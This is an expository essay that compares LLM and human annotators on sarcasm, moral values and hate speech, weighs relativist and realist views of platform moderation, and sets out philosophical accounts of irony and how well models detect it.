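Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, asked 33 people, most of them academics, to rate 100 short texts on scales from 1 to 5. There were 25 texts for each of four qualities: sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Seven LLMs from 2024 or earlier rated the same texts, one of them with two different prompts. The researchers measured agreement within each group by Krippendorff's alpha:

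α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Quality | Agreement among people | Agreement among LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The low alpha for sarcasm has at least two possible explanations besides poor reading. Some of the texts give too little context. Bojić and colleagues counted "You've really outdone yourself this time" as extremely sarcastic, but a proud teacher could say it sincerely. The ratings were also close together. Llama 3.1's ratings of the sarcasm texts, for example, averaged 4.11, with a standard deviation of only 0.31. When most texts get similar ratings, chance alone produces little disagreement, so even small differences between raters lower alpha.

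The LLMs agreed with one another about politics more than the people did, but that doesn't make them better judges. They may have learned the same assumptions from similar training data. One text that the researchers treated as strongly left-wing called universal healthcare essential to a just society. That view is partisan in the United States but much less so in many of the 18 European countries where the human raters worked.

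Bojić and colleagues also tested consistency by running every model on three consecutive days. They used a correlation that equals 1 when ratings are perfectly stable. On sentiment, every model scored at least 0.99. On sarcasm, GPT-3.5 scored 0.84, but the newer GPT-4 scored only 0.30 and Gemini scored slightly below zero. A platform that used one of the unstable models could reach different verdicts on the same joke on different days. Even a stable model can be inaccurate, since it can repeat the same mistake every day.

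More recent models do well by the standard of human agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. The three researchers labelled the texts independently and gave the same instructions to 165 online workers and 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The LLMs tended to disagree about the texts that divided the researchers, and agreement rose when the researchers clarified vague instructions.

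Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and an LLM disagree, the LLM may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both answers. They suggest running several LLMs and having people review the texts on which the LLMs disagree. A platform could do this with posts like the "two buttons" comment. However, the three researchers were all Harvard doctoral students trained in political science. An LLM that agrees with them may share their blind spots, and a community with a different background might read the same texts differently.

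Clearer instructions can't remove every disagreement either. Hate speech has no universally accepted definition, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out, so labellers often rely on their own understanding of it. A platform can write a definition and teach people to apply it consistently, but some may still think the definition is wrong.

### Estimating a hidden true label

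Another approach is to use the pattern of disagreement to estimate which annotators are right. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, did this with more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, covering more than 100,000 texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news. The annotators had marked which of five kinds of moral concern each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For instance, "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" expresses care. An annotator can recognise this without sharing the writer's view, so the task is to identify moral values rather than to judge the post, and it also differs from tests of moral reasoning.

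The researchers assume that each text either expresses a given value or does not, and that this true label is hidden. Each annotator has two error rates, one for missing the value when it is present and one for reporting it when it is absent. A statistical model estimates the true labels and the error rates together, so that the answers of more accurate annotators count for more. For one text, the probability of a true label *k* is

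*P*(*k*) ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*y*₁ | *k*) × θ₂(*y*₂ | *k*) × …,

where π(*k*) is how common that label is overall, and θ₁(*y*₁ | *k*) is the probability that annotator 1 would give the answer *y*₁ if *k* were true. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose that half of all texts express care, and that each annotator reports it in 50% of the texts that express it and 10% of those that don't. Two of five annotators report care in a new text. If care is present, the probability of these answers is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. If it is absent, the probability is 0.1² × 0.9³, or about 0.007. The text therefore has about an 81% chance of expressing care, even though three of the five annotators didn't report it. The result can differ from the majority's answer because, in this example, annotators often miss care but rarely report it when it is absent.

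Skorski and Landowska tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on all the texts. They ranked the models against the human annotators by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of present values a rater detects and the share of absent values the rater leaves unmarked. The models typically ranked in the top quarter, but their ranks varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked below all six human annotators at judging whether a Reddit comment expressed any moral value. GPT-5 mini, which the researchers tested only on news texts, ranked slightly below the middle for authority, loyalty and sanctity.

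On average, the models missed 19.4% of the values that were present, while people missed 52.7%. But the models also reported 16.1% of the values that were absent, compared with 10.1% for people. Which is better depends on how common the value is and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 50 posts in 1,000 express a value. At these rates, a person would miss about 26 of them and wrongly mark 96 others, while a model would miss about 10 and wrongly mark 153. The model would find more of the posts that express the value but make more mistakes in total.

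*A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy* found a similar pattern in Canadian tweets about public health measures. An LLM detected 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, more than most of the five annotators. But it correctly classified only 84% of the other tweets, while every annotator correctly classified at least 94%.

The human error rate in the moral values study depends heavily on assuming there is a single true label. If two careful readers reasonably disagree about whether a text expresses loyalty, the calculation treats one of them as mistaken. The researchers also included each LLM as an additional annotator, so its answers helped determine the labels they scored it against. This could matter most for the news texts, which had only about 1.3 human annotations each.

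As a check, an independent expert reviewed selected posts in which a model had found many more moral values than the annotators had, and sided with the model in most cases. One post asked whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator marked any moral value in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. This supports the claim that people miss a lot. But the expert saw only posts where the model found more than the people did, so the review doesn't show how well the model does on the rest.

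### Irony by group of reader

If readers from different backgrounds see irony in different places, a single label will suit some of them better than others. *EPIC*, the English Perspectivist Irony Corpus (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023), contains 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit. Seventy-four people from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States labelled the replies as ironic or not, with about five people to each reply. They disagreed on 66% of the replies. Among replies with at least five labels, about 30% had two or more votes on each side.

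The majority label matched some groups' judgments less well than others'. White annotators' average agreement with the majority was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), compared with 0.41 for Asian annotators. The gap between Irish (0.50) and Indian (0.41) annotators was about as large but fell just short of statistical significance.

Frenda and colleagues then trained a separate version of BERT on the labels of each group, such as women, Indians or people under 25. All of these versions did worse on the overall majority labels than a version trained on everyone's labels, perhaps partly because they had fewer examples to learn from. The versions were usually more confident when tested on their own group's labels, but only two of the eleven had a higher F1 score on those than on the majority labels. So the experiment provides weaker evidence that a model can learn a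 group's sense of irony from this amount of data than it does that groups label irony differently.

Differences between groups are also easy to exaggerate. In *MultiPICo* (2024), Casola, Frenda and colleagues extended the project to nine languages and 506 annotators. They used an index that is high when people agree within their groups but the groups disagree with each other. In one extreme case, someone cursed Zeus for making them mortal, and someone else replied "Damn you Zeus!" Both men who judged the reply called it ironic, and both women said it wasn't. Overall, age and student status divided people most consistently. But for English, the index was 0.25 when the researchers grouped people by age and 0.21 when they grouped them randomly. Most of the disagreement in the English data therefore seems to be between individuals rather than generations.

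A model's verdicts can also be closer to one group's than another's. Casola and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, matched younger annotators' labels better than older annotators' in seven of the eight languages for which they give figures. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the same test would work on a current model.

A group's labels for hate speech may be valuable because its members know something that others don't. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a collection of tweets about Brexit in which three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three other people judged every tweet. If the immigrants recognised a coded insult that the others missed, a majority vote might discard the best-informed answers. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that researchers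 often confuse two meanings of "bias". A person whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but the average itself may reflect prejudice. They add that demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. In one study, people's use of social media and their views on whether toxic content is a problem greatly helped predict their labels, while gender and education were not important.

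### What the author meant and what readers saw

Labels from readers, however researchers combine them, show only how readers perceived a post. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, instead got labels from the people who wrote the posts. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had already posted. The users also had to explain each sarcastic tweet and rewrite it without the sarcasm. One user's sarcastic tweet thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The writer had berated the user in front of the audience for supposedly lying about having a flight to catch.

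Three other people then judged each of 459 tweets, and the researchers took the majority's answer. The tweets' authors had meant 87 of them sarcastically, and the readers missed 26 of those (30%). The readers also called 50 other tweets sarcastic, so 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were not meant that way. The researchers chose readers who were all of the same gender and from the same country to reduce differences in how they understood sarcasm. A more varied audience might have done worse.

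Oprea and Magdy found a similar gap in an older collection of tweets. Its makers had removed tags such as "#sarcasm" before showing the tweets to annotators, who labelled 58% of the originally tagged tweets as not sarcastic. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy found that an author's earlier posts helped to predict whether the author meant a tweet sarcastically, but not whether annotators would read it as sarcastic. A model trained on readers' labels may therefore learn to predict how readers will interpret a text rather than what its author meant.

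Oprea and Magdy conclude that researchers shouldn't trust readers' labels for sarcasm. That follows if the aim is to find out what authors meant, but Oprea and Magdy also say that readers' interpretations matter for detecting hate speech. Authors can also be unreliable about what they meant. The users in Oprea and Magdy's survey had little reason to lie about old tweets, but someone appealing the removal of a post has an obvious reason to say it was a joke. A platform that accepted every such claim would give people who meant their abuse an easy excuse.

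### Whether a majority can be wrong

What an author meant is a fact about the author, even if nobody else can establish it. In the "two buttons" case, the Oversight Board split over what a commenter meant. Whether it was wrong to post the comment is a different sort of question, and philosophers disagree about what would make an answer correct.

Moral relativists hold that there is no neutral standpoint from which to decide what is good or bad. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) distinguishes this view from the descriptive observation that logic and shared principles can't resolve some moral disagreements. A relativist can hold that a community's settled agreement makes a verdict correct for that community. Moral realists hold that at least some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a whole community can be mistaken, and its agreement is at most evidence that a verdict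 is correct.

The relativist's best argument is that some moral disagreements survive every attempt to settle them. Two people from different cultures can agree about what a cartoon of a prophet depicts, who drew it and whom it upset, and still disagree about whether publishing it was wrong. They could look up the cartoonist's age if they disagreed about it, but there is no comparable method that both cultures accept for settling the moral question. Relativists infer that there is no further fact for either of them to miss. Realists reply that a question can have an answer that nobody knows how to prove, but they still have to explain how anyone could know it.

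The realist can point to moral reformers. People who condemned slavery in societies that accepted it were surely right even before most others agreed with them. If agreement makes a moral verdict correct, their condemnation was incorrect at first. A relativist can answer that slavery violated deeper values those societies already professed, such as mercy or equality before God. This is plausible for some societies, but it fails for any society whose deepest values supported slavery, and there the realist seems to have the better argument.

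Researchers can preserve disagreement in their data without being relativists. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats each label for hate speech as a valid expression of one person's perspective, but a perspective can be sincere, well informed and still mistaken. Fleisig and colleagues say that reasonable people who fully understand a task may disagree, which can leave it without a true answer. That claim suits relativism, but Fleisig and colleagues also warn that the average label may be prejudiced, which a realist can easily explain.

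Under relativism, a worldwide platform has to decide whose agreement counts. Someone in the United States posted the "two buttons" comment about Turkey and Armenia, and someone in Sri Lanka reported it. If the platform used the majority view of all its users, large countries would outvote small ones on the small countries' own history. If it used a separate standard for each country, it would have to accept a majority's contempt for a local minority as correct there. It could also tailor moderation to each user and hide a post only from those who would find it harmful. That might work for crude jokes, but it wouldn't protect the targets of a hate campaign from neighbours who are happy to read it.

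A realist platform could apply one standard everywhere and protect a minority even where most users despise it. But it would have to explain why its view is more likely to be true than the majority's, and the available evidence is a weak basis for such confidence. Skorski and Landowska, for example, used only English texts, mostly from English-speaking countries, and acknowledge the cultural bias that results. If the standard were mistaken, it would also do harm everywhere. A realist platform could still reach different verdicts in different countries, because the same word can be a grave insult in one place and harmless in another. A single principle against degrading people can therefore justify removing a post in one country and leaving it up in another.

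## What irony is and what a reader must work out

Oprea and Magdy's readers missed 30% of the tweets that people had meant sarcastically, though they presumably understood the words. Dictionaries usually define irony as saying one thing and meaning the opposite. *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) opens with an example that fits this definition fairly well, in which someone says "What a brilliant performance" after a disastrous opera debut. The "two buttons" comment fits it badly, because it is hard to say what the opposite of a cartoon would be. Philosophers and linguists have developed three main accounts of irony, which differ over what the speaker is doing and so over what a reader has to notice.

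### Grice: an openly false statement

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice treated irony as one of many ways in which people mean more than they say. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating, which involves following what Grice called maxims: being truthful, relevant, clear and informative enough. Sometimes a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the listener looks for a further point, which Grice called an implicature. For example, a tutor who mentions only a student's excellent English and regular attendance in a reference for a philosophy job implies that the student is no good at philosophy.

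In Grice's example of irony, X has betrayed a man's secret to a business rival, and the man says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about it. They can see that he doesn't believe this, and they know that he knows they can see it. Unless the remark is pointless, he must be trying to convey some closely related proposition. Grice thought the most obvious candidate was the contradictory, that X is not a fine friend.

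A listener at the opera could reason in the same way. The speaker called the performance brilliant, but we both heard it, so she can't believe that, and she knows I can tell. She has no reason to talk nonsense and has done nothing to stop me looking for another meaning. So she wants me to think that the performance was not brilliant. Listeners needn't go through these steps consciously. Grice allowed that they may grasp an implicature intuitively, as long as an argument could replace the intuition.

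One problem is that "not brilliant" is too weak, since it is also true of a mediocre performance. Popa-Wyatt (2014) notes in *Pretence and Echo* that Grice never explains why the implied meaning should be the contradictory rather than a stronger opposite. Like the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, she takes him to mean that irony inverts the speaker's words in some way.

Other ironic remarks contain nothing false to invert. A passenger might ask an overcautious driver who always keeps a full tank, "Do you think we should stop for petrol?" A question is neither true nor false. Or someone might remark that a hotel room costs a thousand dollars a night but comes with breakfast and half a bottle of Australian champagne. All of that may be true, but the speaker is mocking the suggestion that the room is good value. Camp can explain the hotel remark by inverting what the speaker implies instead of what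 the speaker says. For the question, she resorts to the idea that the passenger is only pretending to ask.

Grice himself gave a more damaging example. Two people walk past a car with a shattered window, and one says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact." When the other is baffled, the first explains that he was ironically drawing attention to the broken window. His statement was openly false and its negation was obvious, yet it wasn't ironic. Grice therefore required an ironic remark to also express a critical or hostile attitude, such as contempt. The two later accounts start from that attitude and try to explain what it is about.

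### Sperber and Wilson: an echo

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argue that an ironic speaker echoes a thought in order to show how foolish or inadequate it is. The thought may be one that somebody has expressed or might hold, including the speaker at an earlier time. Popa-Wyatt divides the account into three parts: the speaker attributes a thought to someone, uses words whose content resembles it, and expresses a derogatory attitude towards it. The speaker must leave both the attribution and the attitude unstated. Saying "I thought it was going to be sunny" in the rain isn't ironic, because it openly reports the mistaken hope. "It's ridiculous to think this is fine weather" isn't ironic either, because it states the attitude. "Fine weather!" can be ironic because the listener has to infer both.

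At the opera, the speaker might be echoing the publicity, the singers' own hopes, or the general expectation that opera singers can sing. In one version of a similar story by Guo and colleagues, a singer called Cathy confidently predicts a superb performance. When her fellow singer Amy says afterwards, "Tonight we gave a superb performance," readers can easily tell that she is echoing Cathy.

The account also explains why the remark about the car fails as irony. Nobody had suggested that the windows were intact. Wilson imagines a different conversation, in which one woman complains that her street has become a dumping ground for broken-down cars and another assures her that it hasn't. If the first woman then points to the shattered window and says "Look, that car has all its windows intact", the same sentence is ironic because she is mocking the reassurance.

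Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, tested an early version of the echoic account. They reasoned that if irony requires something to echo, readers should perceive less of it when a story contains nothing earlier for the speaker to echo. The traditional theory that the speaker means the opposite does not predict this. The results favoured the echoic account. But Sperber and Wilson have since allowed speakers to echo unspoken hopes and social norms, which makes the account harder to test, because a remark that seems ironic with nothing before it no longer clearly counts against it.

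It also leads to the standard counterexample. A fisherman watches a rusty, oily boat come into harbour and says, "Ah, the pride of the fleet!" Nobody had said or thought that it was. Sperber and Wilson can reply that he is echoing the norm that owners should keep their boats in good condition. Popa-Wyatt finds this too general, because it doesn't explain why he brings up the idea that this particular boat is the best in the fleet.

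The philosopher Gregory Currie has a harder case. Mary, the gentlest of people, arrives to chair a meeting, and a colleague says, "Heads are about to roll." No norm requires people to chair meetings vengefully, and nobody expected Mary to do so. An echoic theorist could say that the colleague is echoing what some imaginary person might think. But an imaginary person might think almost anything, so almost any sentence would then count as an echo, and echoing would no longer help distinguish irony from other speech.

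### Clark and Gerrig: a pretence

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig see irony as a performance. The speaker pretends to be an ignorant or unwise person talking to a gullible listener who takes the words seriously. The real speaker and listener both see through the pretense and can laugh at the two imaginary people. At the opera, the speaker plays a fan with no ear for music. Mary's colleague plays someone who expects a massacre, and the irony works even if no real person ever expected one.

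Sperber objected that an ironic speaker often can't be playing the person she mocks. Suppose Bill likes to describe himself as very patient. When he loses his temper, Judy says, "Bill is such a patient person." She is mocking Bill's opinion of himself, but she can't be playing Bill, who would have said "I". Currie replied that Judy pretends to have a point of view from which Bill seems patient, which she can do without imitating his voice. This seems right, and it improves on Clark and Gerrig's version. The gullible listener also seems unnecessary. Someone who mutters "Brilliant" when their own plan goes wrong is mocking their earlier hopes, and doesn't need an imaginary audience.

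The shattered window is also a problem for the pretence account. The man pretended to believe that the windows were intact, and he could have done so with hostility, without being ironic. Wilson concludes that a pretence also has to bring to mind people who hold, or might hold, the view. Some defenders of the pretence account accept this, which brings the two accounts close together. Popa-Wyatt combines them. On her view, an ironic speaker pretends to hold one view and in doing so echoes a similar view that someone really holds or could hold. The fisherman pretends to admire the boat, which raises the possibility of someone admiring it and shows how silly that would be. Her account handles the difficult cases better than either account alone, though it keeps some of their vagueness about whose view counts.

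### Applying the accounts to the "two buttons" comment

All three accounts can explain "What a brilliant performance". Grice's most simply explains how the listener gets from praise to criticism. The echoic account is more informative if someone had promised a triumph, and the pretence account if the speaker gushes like a fan.

Grice's account of irony hardly applies to the "two buttons" comment. The user didn't make as if to assert either statement, because the cartoon presents both as options for a character. A reader could still invert them and conclude that the genocide is not a lie and that the Armenians were not terrorists who deserved it. The user presumably believes both of these things, if the majority of the Oversight Board was right. But neither mentions the Turkish government or the conflict between its two positions, one of which denies the event that the other says the victims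 deserved. Grice's general theory of implicature does better, since a reader can ask why anyone would post such a picture and infer a criticism. That inference doesn't require the user to have said anything openly false.

The echoic account fits the words on the buttons well, because they express someone else's claims and the flag shows whose. The Oversight Board's majority cited a public comment that gave much the same reading, that the target of the mockery was "the denialism common in contemporary Turkey" and not the victims. However, irony is supposed to attribute a view tacitly, and a flag over a character's face does so almost explicitly. That makes the user's comment closer to an ordinary political cartoon than to "Fine weather!", although the user's disapproval did remain tacit.

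The user may also have been echoing another commenter. While the case was still open, the Armenian news site Zartonk Media noted that the Board did not have all the comments posted before the meme, and that the meme could have been a reply to one of them. If one of those comments denied the genocide, the user might have been mocking the person who wrote it as well as a government.

Pretence better explains the picture and the emoji. The user shows Turkey sweating over two buttons. According to Zartonk Media, "thinking face" emoji appeared before and after the meme, as if the user were seriously pondering the choice. Popa-Wyatt's combined account fits this case best because the user pretends to find the dilemma difficult and, in doing so, echoes the official claims that create it.

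### Five things to work out

A reader who fully understands an ironic remark has to infer roughly the same things whichever account is right. The last column of the table follows the Board majority's reading.

| What the reader must infer | "What a brilliant performance" | The "two buttons" comment |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The performance was terrible | The genocide happened, and Turkey officially denies it |
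| The speaker's real belief | It was terrible | Both statements are false |
| The view the speaker mocks | It was, or would be, brilliant | The genocide is a lie, and its victims deserved it |
| Who holds that view | The singers, their admirers or an imaginary fan | The Turkish government |
| What the speaker expects | The listener will see the irony | Readers of the page will see the irony |

A reader can get most of this right and still be unsure of the speaker's real belief, as the Board's minority was.

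The last item distinguishes irony from lying. In the story by Guo and colleagues, Amy and Cathy sing off key and some of the audience chuckle. If Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance," she is being ironic, because Cathy was there and Amy expects her to understand. In another version, Amy says the same words to a strict director who may dismiss singers for their mistakes. She doesn't believe the words in either version, but here she is lying because she needs the director to believe them.

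Guo and colleagues also have Amy say it to Bob, who spent the evening in a bar and knows nothing about the show. If she hopes to fool him, she is lying. If she expects her face or tone to give her away, she is being ironic. If she has forgotten that he wasn't there, her irony will probably fail. People who come across a stranger's post are often in Bob's position, and they can't see the stranger's face or hear their tone of voice.

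If Amy has a poor ear and didn't notice the chuckling, she may be mistaken, in which case she believes what she says and isn't mocking anyone. Cathy might hear the same sentence in the same cheerful tone, and would have to rely on what she knows about Amy to tell the difference.

Jokes resemble irony in that the speaker often doesn't mean the words literally and expects others to realise it. But a joke, such as a pun, needn't mock anyone's view. Wilson, in *Irony, Hyperbole, Jokes and Banter*, argues that hyperbole, jokes and banter aren't inherently ironic, although researchers have often treated them as forms of irony in experiments. People who defend a post by saying "I was joking" are claiming only that they didn't mean the words, while those who say "I was being ironic" are claiming to oppose the view the words express. Only the claim of irony could bring a post under Meta's satire exception.

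Sincere extremism is the hardest of these to separate from irony. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift proposed, in the voice of an earnest reformer, that the children of the Irish poor should become food for the rich. *What Moral Virtues are Required to Recognize Irony?* (Deen, 2015) reports that some readers still take the proposal literally. Deen also recalls that a US congressman expressed outrage at an eight-billion-dollar "Abortionplex" with a cinema and a nightclub, which the satirical newspaper *The Onion* had invented. Poe's law, an informal rule of internet discussion, holds that someone will mistake any parody of extremism for the real thing unless the humour is blatant.

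Poe's law is plausible because readers usually detect irony by noticing that nobody sensible could believe the words. Extremists sincerely believe things that most people find absurd, so absurdity is a poor clue to irony in extremist writing. A reader has to know what members of the extremist movement say and whether the writer is one of them.

### Praise, blame and shared standards

The shattered window suggests that irony always involves some evaluation. A person who says "Fine weather!" in a downpour is commenting on the hope for a fine day, and on how badly the day has turned out by comparison, rather than reporting the weather. Irony requires a hope, norm or claim that reality has failed to meet.

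This helps to explain why ironic praise is easier to understand than ironic blame. "What a brilliant performance" makes immediate sense after a disaster, but "What a terrible performance" is puzzling after a triumph unless, say, the singer had spent all week predicting failure. People generally expect performances to be good and friends to be loyal, or at least think they should be, so a speaker can always echo those standards. There is no comparable standard that performances should be bad, so a speaker who wants to praise by blaming usually needs a particular person's doubt or fear to echo.

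The psychologists Roger Kreuz and Sam Glucksberg found this pattern in *How to Be Sarcastic* (1989). Readers found a negative remark about a good outcome more sarcastic if somebody in the story had earlier predicted a bad one. Positive remarks about bad outcomes seemed sarcastic without such a prediction. The asymmetry is only a tendency, though. Colleagues who know how gentle Mary is can recognize "Heads are about to roll" as ironic without any earlier prediction. As Deen points out, people also call a friend an "idiot" to show affection, and the friend can understand this because they already know about the affection.

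If irony relies on a standard, a reader who doesn't know the standard can't work out the criticism. Suppose a waiter in New York writes, "Ten per cent. How generous." Americans will recognise a complaint about a mean tip. A reader from a country where nobody tips may think the waiter is grateful, because that reader understands the words and the amount but doesn't know how much the customer was expected to tip. The reader doesn't have to agree with the standard, so someone who thinks tipping is a ridiculous custom can still understand the complaint.

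For the "two buttons" comment, the relevant standards are that a state shouldn't deny an atrocity or excuse it, and certainly shouldn't do both at once. Most people know these standards, but a reader who has never heard of Turkey's official position won't know that anyone has violated them, and may see only a flag, a sweating man and two vile statements.

Knowledge and intelligence aren't always enough to recognise irony. The Chinese *People's Daily* probably lacked background when it repeated *The Onion*'s story that Kim Jong Un was the sexiest man alive. But Deen argues that people from the same culture, with the same information, also often disagree about whether a remark is ironic. People are less likely to recognise irony that offends their moral beliefs, and more likely to recognise it when it attacks other people's. They may also think that a comedian they like secretly means what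 he says. Deen cites a study of *The Colbert Report*, in which Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit. The study found that conservative viewers tended to believe he really held the views he was parodying.

Deen's remedy is partly moral, in that people should interpret others charitably and not take themselves too seriously. This can help a reader who gets angry before finishing a post, but it can't give the reader missing information about a stranger.

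### How children learn to recognise irony

Children begin to understand irony at about six, according to the studies Deen reviews. Younger children tend to take an ironic remark as the truth or, if they notice it is false, as a lie. At about six, children also begin to judge ironic criticism as less mean than plain criticism, although they find subtle irony meaner than obvious irony.

Psychologists often explain this development by theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. A first-order belief is about the world, as when Amy thinks that she and Cathy sang badly, and a second-order belief is about another belief, as when Amy thinks that Cathy knows they sang badly. Only the second-order belief distinguishes Amy's ironic remark to Cathy from her lie to the director, which is good reason to expect that children need second-order theory of mind to tell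 irony from lying.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Francesca Happé's *Communicative Competence and Theory of Mind in Autism* (1993). Happé grouped autistic participants by whether they passed tests of first-order and second-order belief, then tested their understanding of figurative language. Those who passed only the first-order tests could understand metaphors but had difficulty with irony, while those who also passed the second-order tests did better on irony. Sperber and Wilson's theory predicts this pattern, because an ironic remark is a thought about another thought. But the groups were small, and the participants may have differed in other ways that affected their answers.

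Language ability is one such difference. In *The Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Metaphor* (2005), Courtenay Norbury found that among children with language impairments or autism, knowledge of word meanings predicted understanding of metaphor better than theory of mind did. Her result concerns metaphor, so it doesn't refute the link with irony, but it raises the same doubt. Tests of second-order belief usually involve long stories with complicated questions, so good language skills help children with these tests as well as with irony.

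Evidence from brain disease has a similar weakness. Deen cites research in which people with Parkinson's disease became worse at understanding irony as damage spread in an area associated with theory of mind. But the disease also affects attention and memory, which people need to follow a story. The two abilities also don't always go together in machines. The language models that Guo and colleagues tested were better than people at saying what a speaker expected the listener to think, but worse at judging irony.

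Some irony may not require much reasoning about beliefs. If a father says "Oh, lovely" in the same weary tone whenever someone spills the milk, his child can learn that the phrase means he is annoyed, without considering what he thinks anyone else believes. This won't help much when a stranger says something new and the child has to decide whether the speaker is mocking, lying or mistaken. Second-order theory of mind is probably most useful in those cases.

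### Irony as cover

Some people use the appearance of irony to express a view they do hold, unlike the ironic speakers described so far, who reject the view their words express. For example, a man might regularly post that his country should deport every Muslim, always with a winking emoji. He tells anyone who objects that it was obviously a joke, but he thanks anyone who agrees and suggests where to start.

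Such a writer has two audiences, as ironists often do. When Swift proposed eating children, some readers took him seriously, but those who understood him knew that he didn't mean it. The man with the winking emoji does the reverse. His sympathisers know that he means it, and he wants everyone else to think he is joking, or at least to be unable to prove that he isn't. He is lying when he claims to be joking. In the terms of the table, he has misled outsiders about his real belief, and he may not be mocking any view.

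The philosopher Ronald de Sousa makes a broader accusation, which Deen describes before defending ironists against it. De Sousa argues that a person must share the racist attitude behind a racist joke to find it funny. Someone can understand the joke just by knowing that the stereotype exists, but he thinks nobody can be amused by it if they adopt the stereotype only for the sake of the joke. If so, people who tell racist jokes that they find funny are expressing their real attitudes, even if they say they are being ironic.

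De Sousa's claim is too strong as a general rule. People laugh at jokes about misers and mothers-in-law without believing that these characters are typical, and a joke can be funny because the bigot who narrates it is a fool. His argument also leaves little room for enjoying a parody of racism. But he is right that calling a remark ironic doesn't remove the attitude behind it, and the teller may not be the best judge of what that attitude is.

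Asking whose view the post mocks, and what is wrong with that view, gives better evidence. A satirist can usually answer, but the man with the winking emoji would struggle to, since his posts contain no foolish character and don't exaggerate anyone else's opinion. Someone parodying a bigot would also normally be embarrassed if a bigot took the post literally and supported it, but this man welcomes such support. Neither clue is conclusive in a single post, because good satire is often deadpan and people can explain their own jokes badly.

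The minority thought the user who posted the "two buttons" meme had explained it poorly, but the meme itself contains much of what the winking man's posts lack: a character who looks ridiculous, a flag that identifies him, and two claims that undermine each other. Someone who believed both claims could have posted it, but would have had little reason to show Turkey sweating over them.

Other writers may not have decided what they believe. A teenager who repeats racist memes to shock people might begin by mocking racists, then enjoy the company of people who mean what they post, and eventually agree with them. If someone asked halfway through whether the posts were ironic, the teenager might not know.

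## How well models recognise irony

Researchers have long tested irony detectors on tweets, partly because many people label their own irony with hashtags. *SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018) describes a contest based on 3,000 tweets with the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm or #not. Three students checked which of these were ironic. The organisers then added non-ironic tweets by the same users and deleted the hashtags. Forty-three teams entered, and the winning program found 80% of the ironic tweets in the test, but 37% of the tweets it labelled ironic were not. The organisers had removed from the test any tweet that needed more context, so they would probably have excluded the "two buttons" comment.

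General-purpose LLMs did not do better at first. *SarcasmBench* (2024) tested eleven of them, and classifiers trained specifically to detect sarcasm scored higher. Yakura (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, gave GPT-4 five sarcasm questions from a test for children. In one, an old lady walks into an overgrown garden and exclaims how beautiful it is. Asked to choose what she really thinks of the garden, GPT-4 chose "lovely". It got one of the five questions right, while a comparison group of children aged eight to ten averaged 3.3.

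Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, got a very different result. GPT-4 took their irony test in 15 separate chats and scored higher than a group of 50 people, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. GPT-3.5 recognised every non-ironic remark but missed some of the ironic ones, and Meta's Llama 2 misjudged some of both. Unlike the study's other tests, the irony items were not publicly available, so GPT-4 is less likely to have memorised the answers. Yakura's test had only five questions, so a few that happened to suit GPT-4 badly could have decided its score.

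A high irony score doesn't show how a system recognised the irony. People who praise something that has gone badly are usually being ironic, so a system could score well by looking for praise after a failure, without considering what the speaker wanted anyone to think. To detect this shortcut, a test needs remarks that contradict the facts but aren't ironic, most obviously lies.

### Ten stories in fourteen versions

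Guo and colleagues, whose story about the opera singers Amy and Cathy appeared earlier, designed their test around this problem. They took ten short stories from a psychological study, each ending in a favourable remark. In one, a man who has gained two kilograms tells his doctor, "This is a useful diet." In another, two friends have caught no fish, and one says, "This has been a productive day." They wrote 14 versions of each story, 140 in all, and kept the remark identical in nearly every version.

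Five versions vary how well things went, from a triumph to a disaster. Three add a superficial clue, such as quotation marks around "superb" or the word "however" before the bad news. The other six change what the characters know or want. In one, Cathy predicts a superb performance before the show. Another states that both singers know they sang badly. In two, Amy speaks to Bob, who missed the show, and in the last two she speaks to the strict director.

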